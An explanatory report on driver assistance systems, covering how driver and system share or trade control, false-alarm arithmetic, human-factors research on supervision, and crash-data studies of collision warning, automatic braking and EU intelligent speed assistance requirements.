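# AI assistants that watch the road and guide human drivers: safety, testing and the division of control

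## How a driver and an assistant divide the work of driving

Driver assistance systems sense the road around a vehicle and help the person at the wheel. Most rely on cameras, radar or both. Manufacturers build them into new cars, and drivers can add one to an older car as a phone app or a windscreen camera. Some systems chime when the car closes too fast on the vehicle ahead, some prompt a delivery driver to leave more room, and some brake by themselves just before a crash. The most capable ones steer and hold speed for long stretches of motorway. Unlike driverless taxis, all of these systems require a person in the driver's seat to watch the road.

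An *advisory assistant* informs, warns or coaches the driver and does not move the car. An *intervention* is braking or steering by the system, usually brief and in an emergency. *Blended control* means that the driver and the system steer or work the pedals at the same time, and the car follows their combined input. *Partial automation* steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises and stays responsible. A *takeover* is the driver's return to steering or braking.

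### Watching, judging, deciding, acting

The engineering society SAE International and the standards body ISO publish the same definition of the driving task in separate documents. The ISO version, iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), lists six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The definition excludes choosing the destination.

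A coarser split into watching, judging, deciding and acting makes assistants easier to compare. When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, watching means picking her out from the parked cars, and judging means working out that she is about to step off. Deciding means choosing to brake rather than swerve, and acting means pressing the pedal.

| Arrangement | Watching | Judging | Deciding | Acting |
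|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (a chime for a closing gap) | Driver and system | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| Advice ("slow down for the bend") | Driver and system | Driver and system | System proposes, driver chooses | Driver |
| Intervention (emergency braking) | Driver and system | System, for one kind of emergency | System, for a moment | System, for a moment |
| Blended control (a steering wheel that nudges) | Driver and system | Driver and system | Driver and system, continuously | Both at once |
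| Partial automation | System, with the driver supervising | System, with the driver checking | System moment to moment; driver decides when to step in | System, until the driver takes over |

The driver has to watch in every row, but the rows differ in how much else the driver has to do, and so in how much reason the driver has to keep watching.

A warning leaves the driver to choose a response, while advice supplies one. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that people who follow advice react more slowly and in a less coordinated way than people who work out the actions themselves. People who follow advice also get no practice in working out what to do.

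The lower rows differ in whether the driver and the system take turns. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished the two cases in 1978. In their terms, a human and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time and *trade* it when they work on the task at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies this distinction to cars. Partial automation is traded control because the driver hands over the driving, supervises it and occasionally takes it back. Emergency braking is also traded control, but the system triggers the trade. Blended control is shared control. In one common form, called haptic, a motor applies guiding torque to the steering wheel, which stays directly coupled to the road wheels, and the driver feels the torque and can yield or push back. Warnings are not shared control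 because the system only makes suggestions, which the driver alone carries out. A car can combine shared and traded control. If it has a guiding steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

The levels of driving automation cover only part of this table. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems by how much of the driving task they perform on a sustained basis. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, at Level 2 it handles both, and in either case the driver supervises. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole task while it is engaged. The levels exclude warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking, because neither changes the driver's role. Partial automation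 is Level 2, where most systems on sale operate, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026).

SAE defines each party's role by what the design expects of it. A driver who stops looking at the road with cruise control on "still has the role of driver", in SAE's words, but is neglecting it. A level therefore specifies who should be watching the road, and experiments are needed to find out whether that person does.

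### From a hazard to an avoided crash

An advisory assistant prevents a crash only if a whole sequence of things goes right:

1. *Detection.* The system picks up the hazard.
2. *Selection.* The software treats this hazard as worth an alert, and stays quiet about things that are not.
3. *Timing.* The alert comes while there is still room to respond.
4. *Comprehension.* The driver grasps what the alert is about.
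5. *Action.* The driver does what the situation needs.
6. *Outcome.* Crashes fall among the people who drive with the system.

Developers can test detection quickly by running software over recorded video and counting hits. Measuring outcome requires years of crash records from a great many cars. Detection results can't substitute for outcome results because failures can occur at each step in between. Suppose each of the first five steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the step before it succeeded. The driver then responds correctly to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the hazards. A developer could therefore report a 90% detection rate accurately while revealing very little about driving.

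Each step can also fail for reasons unrelated to the others. A camera may detect every cyclist, but the software may then alert the driver to all of them, including those behind a barrier. A correct alert may come too late, or it may come in time but as a beep that the driver mistakes for the seat-belt reminder.

Comprehension is especially hard to observe. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a car that is driving itself towards unfamiliar roadworks and asks the person in the driver's seat to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The glance may reflect understanding or just compliance, and the answer may express willingness to help more than readiness to steer. Feng argues that looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to step in and being able to control the car are separate and develop at different rates. The example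 concerns Level 3, where the driver may legitimately watch a film, but the same distinction applies to warnings. A gaze tracker can detect that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver knows why the brake lights ahead matter.

Even when drivers respond correctly to an alert, crashes may not decrease. Some of those who braked would have braked anyway, and others change how they drive once they have the device, which researchers call *behavioural adaptation*. De Winter and colleagues cite a 1998 simulator experiment in which drivers with adaptive cruise control went faster than drivers without it, and a mid-century precedent in which ships fitted with radar sailed faster through busy waters. Such adaptation can offset part of a safety benefit that every earlier test has correctly measured.

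A lower crash rate among cars with an assistant doesn't prove that the assistant prevents crashes, because its buyers may be more careful people with newer tyres. Feng raises a related problem with assistants that choose when to prompt the driver. Their prompts can look helpful merely because the system issued them in easier situations or to more responsive drivers.

### Why most alerts can be false

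Deciding when to alert the driver is hard because hazards are rare. Suppose a driver meets one real hazard in every 1,000 minutes of driving, or nearly 17 hours, and the software decides every second whether to alert. It makes 60,000 decisions in that time. If it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the seconds in which nothing is wrong, the driver hears about 60 false alarms for each true alert, even if the software never misses a real hazard.

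The general formula is Bayes' rule:

share of alerts that are true = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the chance that any given second contains a hazard (1 in 60,000), *d* is the chance that the system catches it (taken as 1) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (0.001). About 1.6% of alerts are true. Better detection cannot raise this share, because *d* is already 1. For false alerts to be only as common as true ones, the developers would have to cut *f* sixtyfold, to about 1 in 60,000. The system already gets 99.9% of its decisions right, but a device that never alerted would get 99.998% right, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here.

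Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made this argument about radar-based warnings before many cars had them. They showed that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will mostly produce alarms that no collision would have followed. The numbers above are illustrative, and two things would improve them. First, false decisions cluster, so an overhead sign may set off the software for five seconds running but the driver hears only one alert. Second, a looser definition of "hazard" raises *p*. With ten hazards per 1,000 minutes, the ratio drops to about six to one, which is still poor.

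Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, use "false alarm" for a random activation that corresponds to no threat. A *nuisance alert* is factually correct but of no use at that moment, like a warning about a car for which the driver is already braking. The calculation leaves out nuisance alerts, so a real driver may have to put up with more than 60 unhelpful alerts.

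Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the true ones, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* recounts 1985 work by Robert Sorkin and David Woods suggesting that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold, such as alerting only when two successive decisions agree. If the software's errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the driver would hear a false alarm about once in 280 hours. But errors are seldom independent, because the same sign or shadow is usually still in view a second later. The rule also delays alerts by a second.

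### What a second costs

A car is travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) when a stopped car comes into view 150 m ahead. The time to collision, meaning the distance divided by the closing speed, is 4.5 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 50 m before braking begins. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes a further v²/(2a) = 33.3²/14, or about 79 m. The car stops after about 129 m, 21 m short of the stopped car.

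If the system takes one second longer to issue its alert, and the driver starts to react only when it sounds, the car covers another 33 m at full speed, so it needs about 163 m in total to stop but has only 150 m.

| Speed | Time before braking starts | Braking | Distance to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 129 m | Stops 21 m short |
| 120 km/h | 2.5 s | 7 m/s² | 163 m | Hits the car at about 48 km/h |
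| 120 km/h | 1.5 s | 5 m/s² | 161 m | Hits the car at about 38 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 2.5 s | 7 m/s² | 125 m | Stops 25 m short |

The spare 21 m is 0.6 seconds at this speed. Once the stopped car comes into view, the assistant has that long to capture the image, process it, wait for any second opinion and start the alert. If the driver waits for the end of a two-second spoken sentence, the car travels 67 m. The table's other rows show that the same slow alert is good enough at 100 km/h, but even an instant one is too late at 120 km/h on a slippery road.

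De Winter and colleagues describe this conflict in general terms. A liberal threshold gives people time to respond but causes more false alarms, and a strict one may leave them too little time. Developers can ease the conflict with better sensors, but they cannot remove it by adjusting the threshold.

If a warning comes too late for the driver to react, automatic braking may not prevent the crash either. De Winter and colleagues give a time to collision of 0.8 seconds as an example of when emergency braking engages. At 120 km/h, that leaves 27 m to a stopped vehicle, and a car braking at 7 m/s² would still hit it at about 98 km/h. Braking this late is far more effective at city speeds.

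### What happens to a driver who supervises

The 1.5 seconds in that calculation applies to a driver who is already paying attention. Partial automation removes much of what keeps a driver attentive. Human-factors researchers explained how in the field's founding papers, most of which are about aircraft and industrial plants.

Bainbridge notes that when a designer automates everything that can be automated, the human is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, she says that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks down.

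*Complacency* adds a learned effect to this natural limit. People check a system less because it has usually been right, which is reasonable given their experience. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2018 driving experiment in which participants whose automation had worked every time braked later in a critical scene than participants whose automation worked half the time, and later than people driving manually, perhaps because they assumed that the car would deal with it. According to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review, this kind of monitoring depends on the person's workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how plainly it displays its own state. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites evidence that people look at the road less even with assistance simpler than partial automation.

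A driver can also look at the road and miss what matters. Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides *situation awareness* into perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what comes next. De Winter and colleagues illustrate it with a parked sports car whose front wheels are turned outward. An aware driver sees the wheels, realises that the car may pull out, and expects to brake. A driver who has been supervising for forty minutes may see only a parked car. Rebuilding the full picture takes time. Bainbridge notes that plant operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas the driver in the calculation above had 4.5 seconds.

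Automated driving makes it easy for drivers to stop paying attention, but it does not always reduce their awareness. De Winter and colleagues note experiments in which automation improved awareness, apparently because drivers with a motive to stay alert used their spare capacity to look around.

*Mode confusion* is a narrower failure, in which the driver acts correctly for a state that the system is no longer in. Suppose a car's lane centring switches off at a faded road marking while its cruise control stays on. The car still holds its speed and feels automated, so the driver doesn't steer, and the car drifts out of its lane. This confusion is more likely when a system has more functions and changes state by itself, as current cars do. De Winter and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers had trouble telling which functions were active.

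Drivers may also lose skill when automation does the driving. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skill this way, and pointed out that they take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal. For driving, this remains largely a hypothesis. De Winter and colleagues call the experimental evidence scarce, partly because a proper test would need one group to give up automation for a long period. In the classic laboratory study, people who had learned to keep a model aeroplane on target were worse at it after one or two years without practice. They recovered in about 15 minutes, which is mildly reassuring, but a takeover on the road is shorter than that.

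Parasuraman and Riley gave the two opposite errors of reliance their usual names. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. As an example of misuse, de Winter and colleagues cite a 2017 review of 158 errors by drivers who followed wrong satellite navigation directions or went without needed ones; 28% of the cases involved a death. For disuse, they cite drivers who leave lane-keeping assistance off and explain that "the system annoys me". Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who set thresholds without considering how rare the event is. The 60-to-1 problem therefore also leads drivers to switch the device off, which means they lose the one true alert too.

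Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, link both errors to trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. They also call for *resolution*, meaning that trust should rise and fall with capability. A driver who trusts lane centring equally on a clear motorway and through roadworks has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average. Marketing can miscalibrate trust from the start. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* cites companies that advertise "autonomous driving" while relying on the driver to intervene.

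Trust is an attitude, and it does not by itself determine reliance, which is a behaviour. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) tried to model the connection in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Sixteen people drove a simulated Level 3 car past construction zones and could switch the automation on or off. In the model, a driver uses the automation when trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or mental workload is above one. Trust and perceived risk, alone or together, accounted for most participants' choices, and workload mattered for only one person. The workload result in particular may not generalise well, because the sample was small and the participants were all aged 19 to 31 and had no second task to occupy them.

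Researchers still disagree about how much automation itself causes these problems. In de Winter and colleagues' paper, David Abbink blames the choice to trade control. He argues that a driver whose hands stay on a wheel that guides them never leaves the task, and so never has to return to it. A co-author answers that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. They eventually agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. But a quiet motorway, about the simplest place to drive, is also where a supervisor will find it hardest to keep watching, by Bainbridge's argument.

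## Forward collision warning: what crash data show

A forward collision warning sounds when a car is about to run into the vehicle ahead. By the 2023 model year, more than 90% of new cars in the United States had one, according to Business Wire, and about as many had automatic emergency braking. Researchers can therefore use data from millions of cars to check whether crashes fall.

### When the warning sounds

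The software has to estimate the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Radar measures both directly. A camera can estimate the time from the image alone, without measuring either, by dividing the vehicle's width in the image by the rate at which that width is growing. If the vehicle is 100 pixels wide and growing by 25 pixels a second, contact is 100/25 = 4 seconds away at current speeds, whether it is a small car nearby or a lorry farther off.

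The warning sounds when the time to collision drops below a threshold. For a driver who is looking elsewhere, the threshold has to cover both the reaction and the braking:

threshold = r + v / (2a)

Here *r* is the reaction time, *v* the closing speed and *a* the deceleration. With the earlier values of *r* = 1.5 seconds and *a* = 7 m/s², the threshold is 2.2 seconds at a closing speed of 36 km/h, 2.9 seconds at 72 km/h and 3.6 seconds at 108 km/h. A single fixed threshold would trigger warnings too early in slow traffic or too late on a motorway.

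The formula also assumes that the vehicle ahead holds its speed. When two cars are both travelling at 100 km/h, 30 m apart, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. If the front car brakes at 7 m/s², then one second later the distance divided by the closing speed gives 3.8 seconds, but the cars will touch in 1.9 seconds. Software that estimates the front car's deceleration can warn sooner, but it also gives more alerts when the driver ahead only taps the brakes.

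Even with a perfect sensor, a warning system would produce nuisance alerts. An attentive driver who is approaching a stopped car at 72 km/h and plans to brake at a firm 4 m/s² can wait until 2.5 seconds before contact to start braking. A warning timed for a distracted driver sounds at 2.9 seconds, which is too early for the attentive one. Delaying it to 2.4 seconds would avoid this nuisance alert, but a distracted driver would then hit the stopped car at about 44 km/h. The system can't distinguish between the two drivers unless it also monitors the driver.

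### When the car brakes by itself

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes automatic emergency braking as a system that detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is already braking. The system can act later than a warning because a computer needs almost no reaction time. Waiting also helps avoid needless hard braking, which can cause a rear-end crash and is therefore a more serious error than an annoying false warning.

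Braking late limits how much the car can slow before impact. If the system acts 0.8 seconds before contact, as in the earlier example, a car travelling at 36 km/h can just avoid hitting a stopped car (ignoring the time the brakes take to build pressure). At 72 km/h, the car still crashes, but at about 48 km/h and with 44% of the energy it would have had without braking. Because braking can prevent an injury even when it doesn't prevent the crash, crash studies count injury crashes separately.

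### Counting crashes that did not happen

A crash that never happened leaves no record, so researchers have to estimate how many crashes warnings prevent. One way is to compare cars of the same model with and without the feature. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, did this using police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014, when the systems were still optional extras. She works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. She measured crashes per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year). Comparing within a model removes differences between types of car, such as sports cars and minivans, but not differences between buyers who pay extra for a safety option and those who decline it.

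A second method needs only crash records. Its largest user is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and eleven carmakers pool data and the non-profit MITRE runs the analysis. Being hit from behind depends on how much a car is on the road, and hardly at all on whether that car has a forward collision warning. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) therefore uses rear-end crashes in which the car was struck as a *control*, and compares them with those in which it did the striking:

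effectiveness = 1 − (S₁ / C₁) / (S₀ / C₀)

*S* is the number of striking crashes and *C* the number of control crashes, for cars with the feature (1) and without it (0). Suppose cars with automatic braking struck others 300 times and were struck 600 times, while cars without it struck others 2,000 times and were struck 2,000 times. The ratios of striking to control crashes are 0.5 and 1, so the estimated effectiveness is 50%. Dividing by control crashes adjusts for there being far fewer cars with the feature.

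The control corrects for exposure to traffic, but not for how cautiously people drive. A careful driver who keeps a long gap strikes fewer cars but may be struck about as often as anyone else, and the formula counts that difference as an effect of the equipment. PARTS adjusts for factors found in police reports or build records, such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather and vehicle type, but those records don't include driving style. The equipment could also affect the control. If automatic braking made cars 10% more likely to be hit from behind, a true reduction of 45% would appear as 50%.

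The feature's effect is also hard to measure in newer cars, because they crash less for other reasons and nearly all of them have it. PARTS measured how crash odds changed with model year from 2015 to 2019 among cars without the feature, extended that trend forward, and subtracted it from the results for later models. This is sensible, but it assumes that the trend continued in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which nobody can check when so few later cars lack the feature.

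Insurers' records provide a partly independent check. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compares how often owners of different cars make claims. Claims include minor crashes that police did not attend. But they also mix many kinds of crash, so percentage reductions in claims look small beside those from police reports. If rear-end crashes made up a quarter of claims and automatic braking halved them, total claims would fall by only 12.5%.

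### A warning alone, and a warning with braking

Cicchino found that cars with a warning alone had 27% fewer rear-end striking crashes than the same models without it, and 20% fewer with injuries. With a warning and automatic braking, the reductions were 50% and 56%. A low-speed braking system that worked only up to 19 mph (31 km/h) and gave the driver no warning first cut rear-end striking crashes by 43%. It did better than a warning that relied on the driver to respond, though comparisons between systems are less reliable than the individual figures because the groups contain different car models.

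The first release of this research estimated that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by about 40%. A later revision added another carmaker and more crash data. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) records that revision and estimates that automatic braking on every vehicle would have prevented at least 700,000 police-reported rear-end crashes in 2013.

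*Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2017-2021* compared systems from one manufacturer, matching 11.2 million vehicles to police reports from 14 states and using the control-crash method. The warning alone cut rear-end striking crashes by 14%, automatic braking guided by a camera cut them by 40%, and automatic braking that used radar, with or without a camera, cut them by 49%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 25%, 53% and 57%. The warning alone thus reduced injury crashes more than crashes overall, the reverse of Cicchino's result, so these two studies do not make clear whether a warning has any special effect on injuries.

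Both studies found that a warning combined with automatic braking prevents more crashes than a warning alone. A warning can fail because the driver doesn't understand it or doesn't act on it, and automatic braking bypasses both steps. The difference in crashes prevented is therefore a rough measure of how many crashes result from those failures. By Cicchino's figures, adding braking prevents nearly a third of the crashes that remain with a warning alone.

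The PARTS study is much larger, covering 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, model years 2015 to 2023. Of these, 7.7 million appear in crash reports from 16 states. The study gives no figure for the warning alone because every car with automatic braking also had the warning, and few newer cars had only the warning.

| Feature (PARTS) | Crash type | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
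|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and automatic braking | Striking a vehicle from behind | −49.1% | −55.3% | −41.8% |
| Pedestrian automatic braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | −8.5% (injury crashes only) | −7.9% | −10.0% |
| Lane departure warning alone | Running off the road | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| The same, plus lane keeping | Running off the road | −5.3% | −9.2% | No significant change |
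| The same, plus lane centring | Running off the road | −4.4% | −10.6% | −12% |

The 49.1% figure has a narrow 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 49.7%, but the interval accounts only for chance error, not for the biases described above. The figure is an average over systems that differ by maker, model and even trim level. It rose from 45.5% for 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for 2021–2023 models, so the systems appear to have improved. The smaller effect on the most serious crashes may come from high speeds and impaired drivers, which PARTS suggests the systems were not designed to handle. There were too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone.

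Results from 2026 fit this pattern. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, UMTRI (2026), matched about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to over 700,000 crashes in 18 states. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that automatic braking reduced injury crashes by 57% and lane keeping reduced them by 14%. GM partnered in the research and supplied the equipment records. It presents the results as support for its safety features, and lists automatic braking and lane keeping as standard on its US models under $30,000.

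Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes HLDI's newest claims study, which compared six bundles of features on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Cars with only automatic braking had 13% fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles* (2026) reports that the largest reduction for any bundle was 39%. The average claim cost more, partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because fewer claims were for cheap low-speed bumps.

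### Pedestrians and darkness

The 8.5% figure for pedestrians and cyclists is about a sixth of the rear-end figure and much less certain, with an interval from 3.6% to 13.2%. A pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van a second before impact, whereas a car ahead has usually been in view for some time. Every car with pedestrian braking also had ordinary automatic braking, but only some of the comparison cars did, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of pedestrian braking.

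PARTS found that automatic braking prevented fewer rear-end crashes in the dark, and at dawn and dusk, than in daylight. It found no such difference for pedestrian braking, but the sample may have been too small to show one. Tests also suggest that darkness reduces performance. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in 2024 that its research had shown pedestrian systems "weren't performing well in the dark" (Carrier Management, 2024).

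The rear-end benefit was also smaller in bad weather, on wet or icy roads, for older drivers and for full-size pickups. MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* examined the same data for types of crashes that involved cars with these features more often than expected. Cars with automatic braking were overrepresented in rear-end crashes on curves, on winter roads and among older drivers. For pedestrian braking, crashes involving people aged 15 to 19 stood out. MITRE flags these for further research but gives no cause.

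### What drivers switch off

PARTS identified which cars had the warning from carmakers' lists of the equipment on each car when it left the factory. It did not record whether the system was on, so a car still counts as having the warning even if the driver disabled it on the first day. The estimates therefore reflect how people use the feature in practice, including drivers who turn it off.

Drivers seem more likely to leave automatic braking on than lane keeping. Edmunds' *IIHS Finds Automation Does Little to Make Your Car Safer* reports that most drivers leave automatic braking on because it is unobtrusive in normal driving. Lane keeping acts far more often, sometimes when the driver meant to cross the line. PARTS cites a 2024 IIHS survey of use in which lane keeping was on less than the other features, and thinks this probably lowers the measured benefit of lane features.

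How far the measured effect of a feature understates its effect in use depends on how many drivers switch it off. If half of drivers switched lane keeping off, and they were otherwise like the rest, the measured effect of 5.3% would imply about 10.6% among cars with it on. If a fifth switched automatic braking off, a measured 49% would imply about 61% in use. Disuse could therefore explain part of why lane features appear weak, but even doubling their measured effect leaves it far below that of automatic braking. False alarms are another reason drivers switch warnings off.

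### Does partial automation add anything?

Carmakers usually sell partial automation on cars that already have these crash-avoidance features. Such a car's low crash rate may come entirely from emergency braking, so the useful comparison is with cars that have emergency braking but not partial automation.

There are reasons to expect a benefit. Automotive Fleet notes that adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and fewer lane changes, and that lane centring should in theory prevent drifting, whereas lane departure prevention reacts only once drifting has begun. The PARTS table shows little sign of a benefit from lane centring. Adding it to lane keeping barely changed the estimates, although some of the cars with lane centring may not have combined it with speed control.

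When HLDI first studied partial automation itself, using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, it had just under 9,000 insured vehicle years of data, too few to draw conclusions (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2020). By 2021, with more data, it found that property damage claims were 8% lower for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT lowered them further. For 2013–2017 BMW and Mini cars, eDriving reports a 13% reduction with warning and braking, and 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation, Driving Assistant Plus, brought no significant further gain. Adaptive cruise control may help in some cars, or its buyers may have been safer drivers.

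Claims records do not show what kind of road a crash happened on, so *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), an IIHS study of the same Nissan and BMW systems, used police reports instead. It compared rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on motorway-type roads, where the systems are meant to work, then repeated the comparison on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers would seldom use them.

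The BMW system showed no significant advantage over lane departure prevention alone. Rogues with ProPILOT crashed less than Rogues with only the crash-avoidance features, both on the motorway-type roads and on the slow roads, where ProPILOT was mostly off. ProPILOT can hardly have caused the difference on the slow roads, so something else about the cars or their owners probably did, and that could also explain the motorway result. Harkey concluded that "partial automation is a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

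The comparison with heated seats goes somewhat beyond the data. These studies did not find a benefit, but that does not show there is none, and they cover early systems that required hands on the wheel. Crash reports from 12 states also showed no evidence of a difference between Cadillacs with Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, and similar cars without it, but the Cadillac numbers were small. A better test would compare crashes per mile with the automation on and off, for the same drivers on the same roads, but police reports seldom record whether it was on.

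Manufacturers have said more about their ratings than about whether forward collision warning prevents crashes. Claims Journal reported that when IIHS separately rated the driver monitoring in partial automation systems in 2024, Toyota replied that it considers performance in third-party tests, which does not address crash prevention.

### The US braking rule

Almost all new American cars have automatic braking because twenty carmakers voluntarily pledged in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The pledge required only modest braking performance. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

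NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The car must also brake automatically when a crash is imminent, at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and up to 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

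Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a new one. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule.

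NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Better systems could prevent crashes that current ones miss in those conditions, so the results can also be used to argue for the rule. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". The alliance's president, John Bozzella, said in 2024 that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive.

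The arithmetic of braking gives some support to the complaint about frustrated drivers. To avoid hitting a stopped car from 62 mph, a system braking at 7 m/s² must start 55 m away, 2 seconds before impact would occur. From 25 mph, it can wait until 0.8 seconds before impact. In the extra 1.2 seconds, the vehicle ahead may turn off or the driver may change lanes, and the system will have braked hard at motorway speed unnecessarily. Estimating how often this would happen requires data, and NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and its dangers as part of the proposal.

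## Intelligent speed assistance: advice required by law

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares a vehicle's speed with the legal limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. ISA may respond several times on one trip, whereas a collision warning deals with a rare emergency. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) has required ISA in the EU in new types of car, van, lorry and bus since 6 July 2022, and in all newly registered ones since 7 July 2024. It now also requires a distraction warning.

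Under the regulation, ISA must leave the driver able to exceed the speed limit. The driver must also be able to switch the system off, and it must come back on each time the vehicle starts.

### How the car finds the limit

The system can read signs with a camera, look up the limit on a digital map, receive signals from roadside equipment, or combine these. A camera can read a temporary roadworks sign that is missing from the map, but a lorry may block its view. Some signs, such as those marking the end of a limit, show no number, so the software needs the default limit for that country and type of road. A map can store those limits, but it is only useful if the system can identify which road the car is on.

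The tests are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). In one, testers put up speed signs that are missing from the car's map, and the system must show the new limit within two seconds of passing each sign. In another, they drive 400 km on public roads, with at least a quarter of the distance on each of three road types (urban, non-urban and motorway-type) and at least 15% in darkness. They then calculate:

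accuracy = distance with the correct limit / total distance

The system must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each road type. If the three road types made up equal shares of the route, a system could pass with 100% on motorways, 90% on country roads and 80% in towns, where most of the pedestrians are. At 90% accuracy, someone who drives 12,000 km a year would have the wrong limit for 1,200 km. Errors could be more frequent in everyday use, because the requirement does not cover damaged or hidden signs, fog, heavy rain or snow.

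The formula also counts all errors equally, although a limit that is too low produces false alarms and one that is too high leaves a speeding driver without a warning. Manufacturers must keep the system this accurate for 14 years, but they have to provide free map updates for only seven.

### Four kinds of feedback

| Form | What happens above the limit | Latest start | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
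| Light and sound | The displayed limit flashes, then a sound or voice follows | Light 1.5 s, sound 3 to 6 s | Sound 5 s |
| Light and pedal | The displayed limit flashes, then the accelerator vibrates or pushes back | Light 1.5 s, pedal 3 to 6 s | Pedal 12 s |
| Pedal alone | The accelerator pushes back | 1.5 s | 20 s |
| Power limit | The system cuts engine power to bring the car down to the limit | 1.5 s | Until the driver overrides it |

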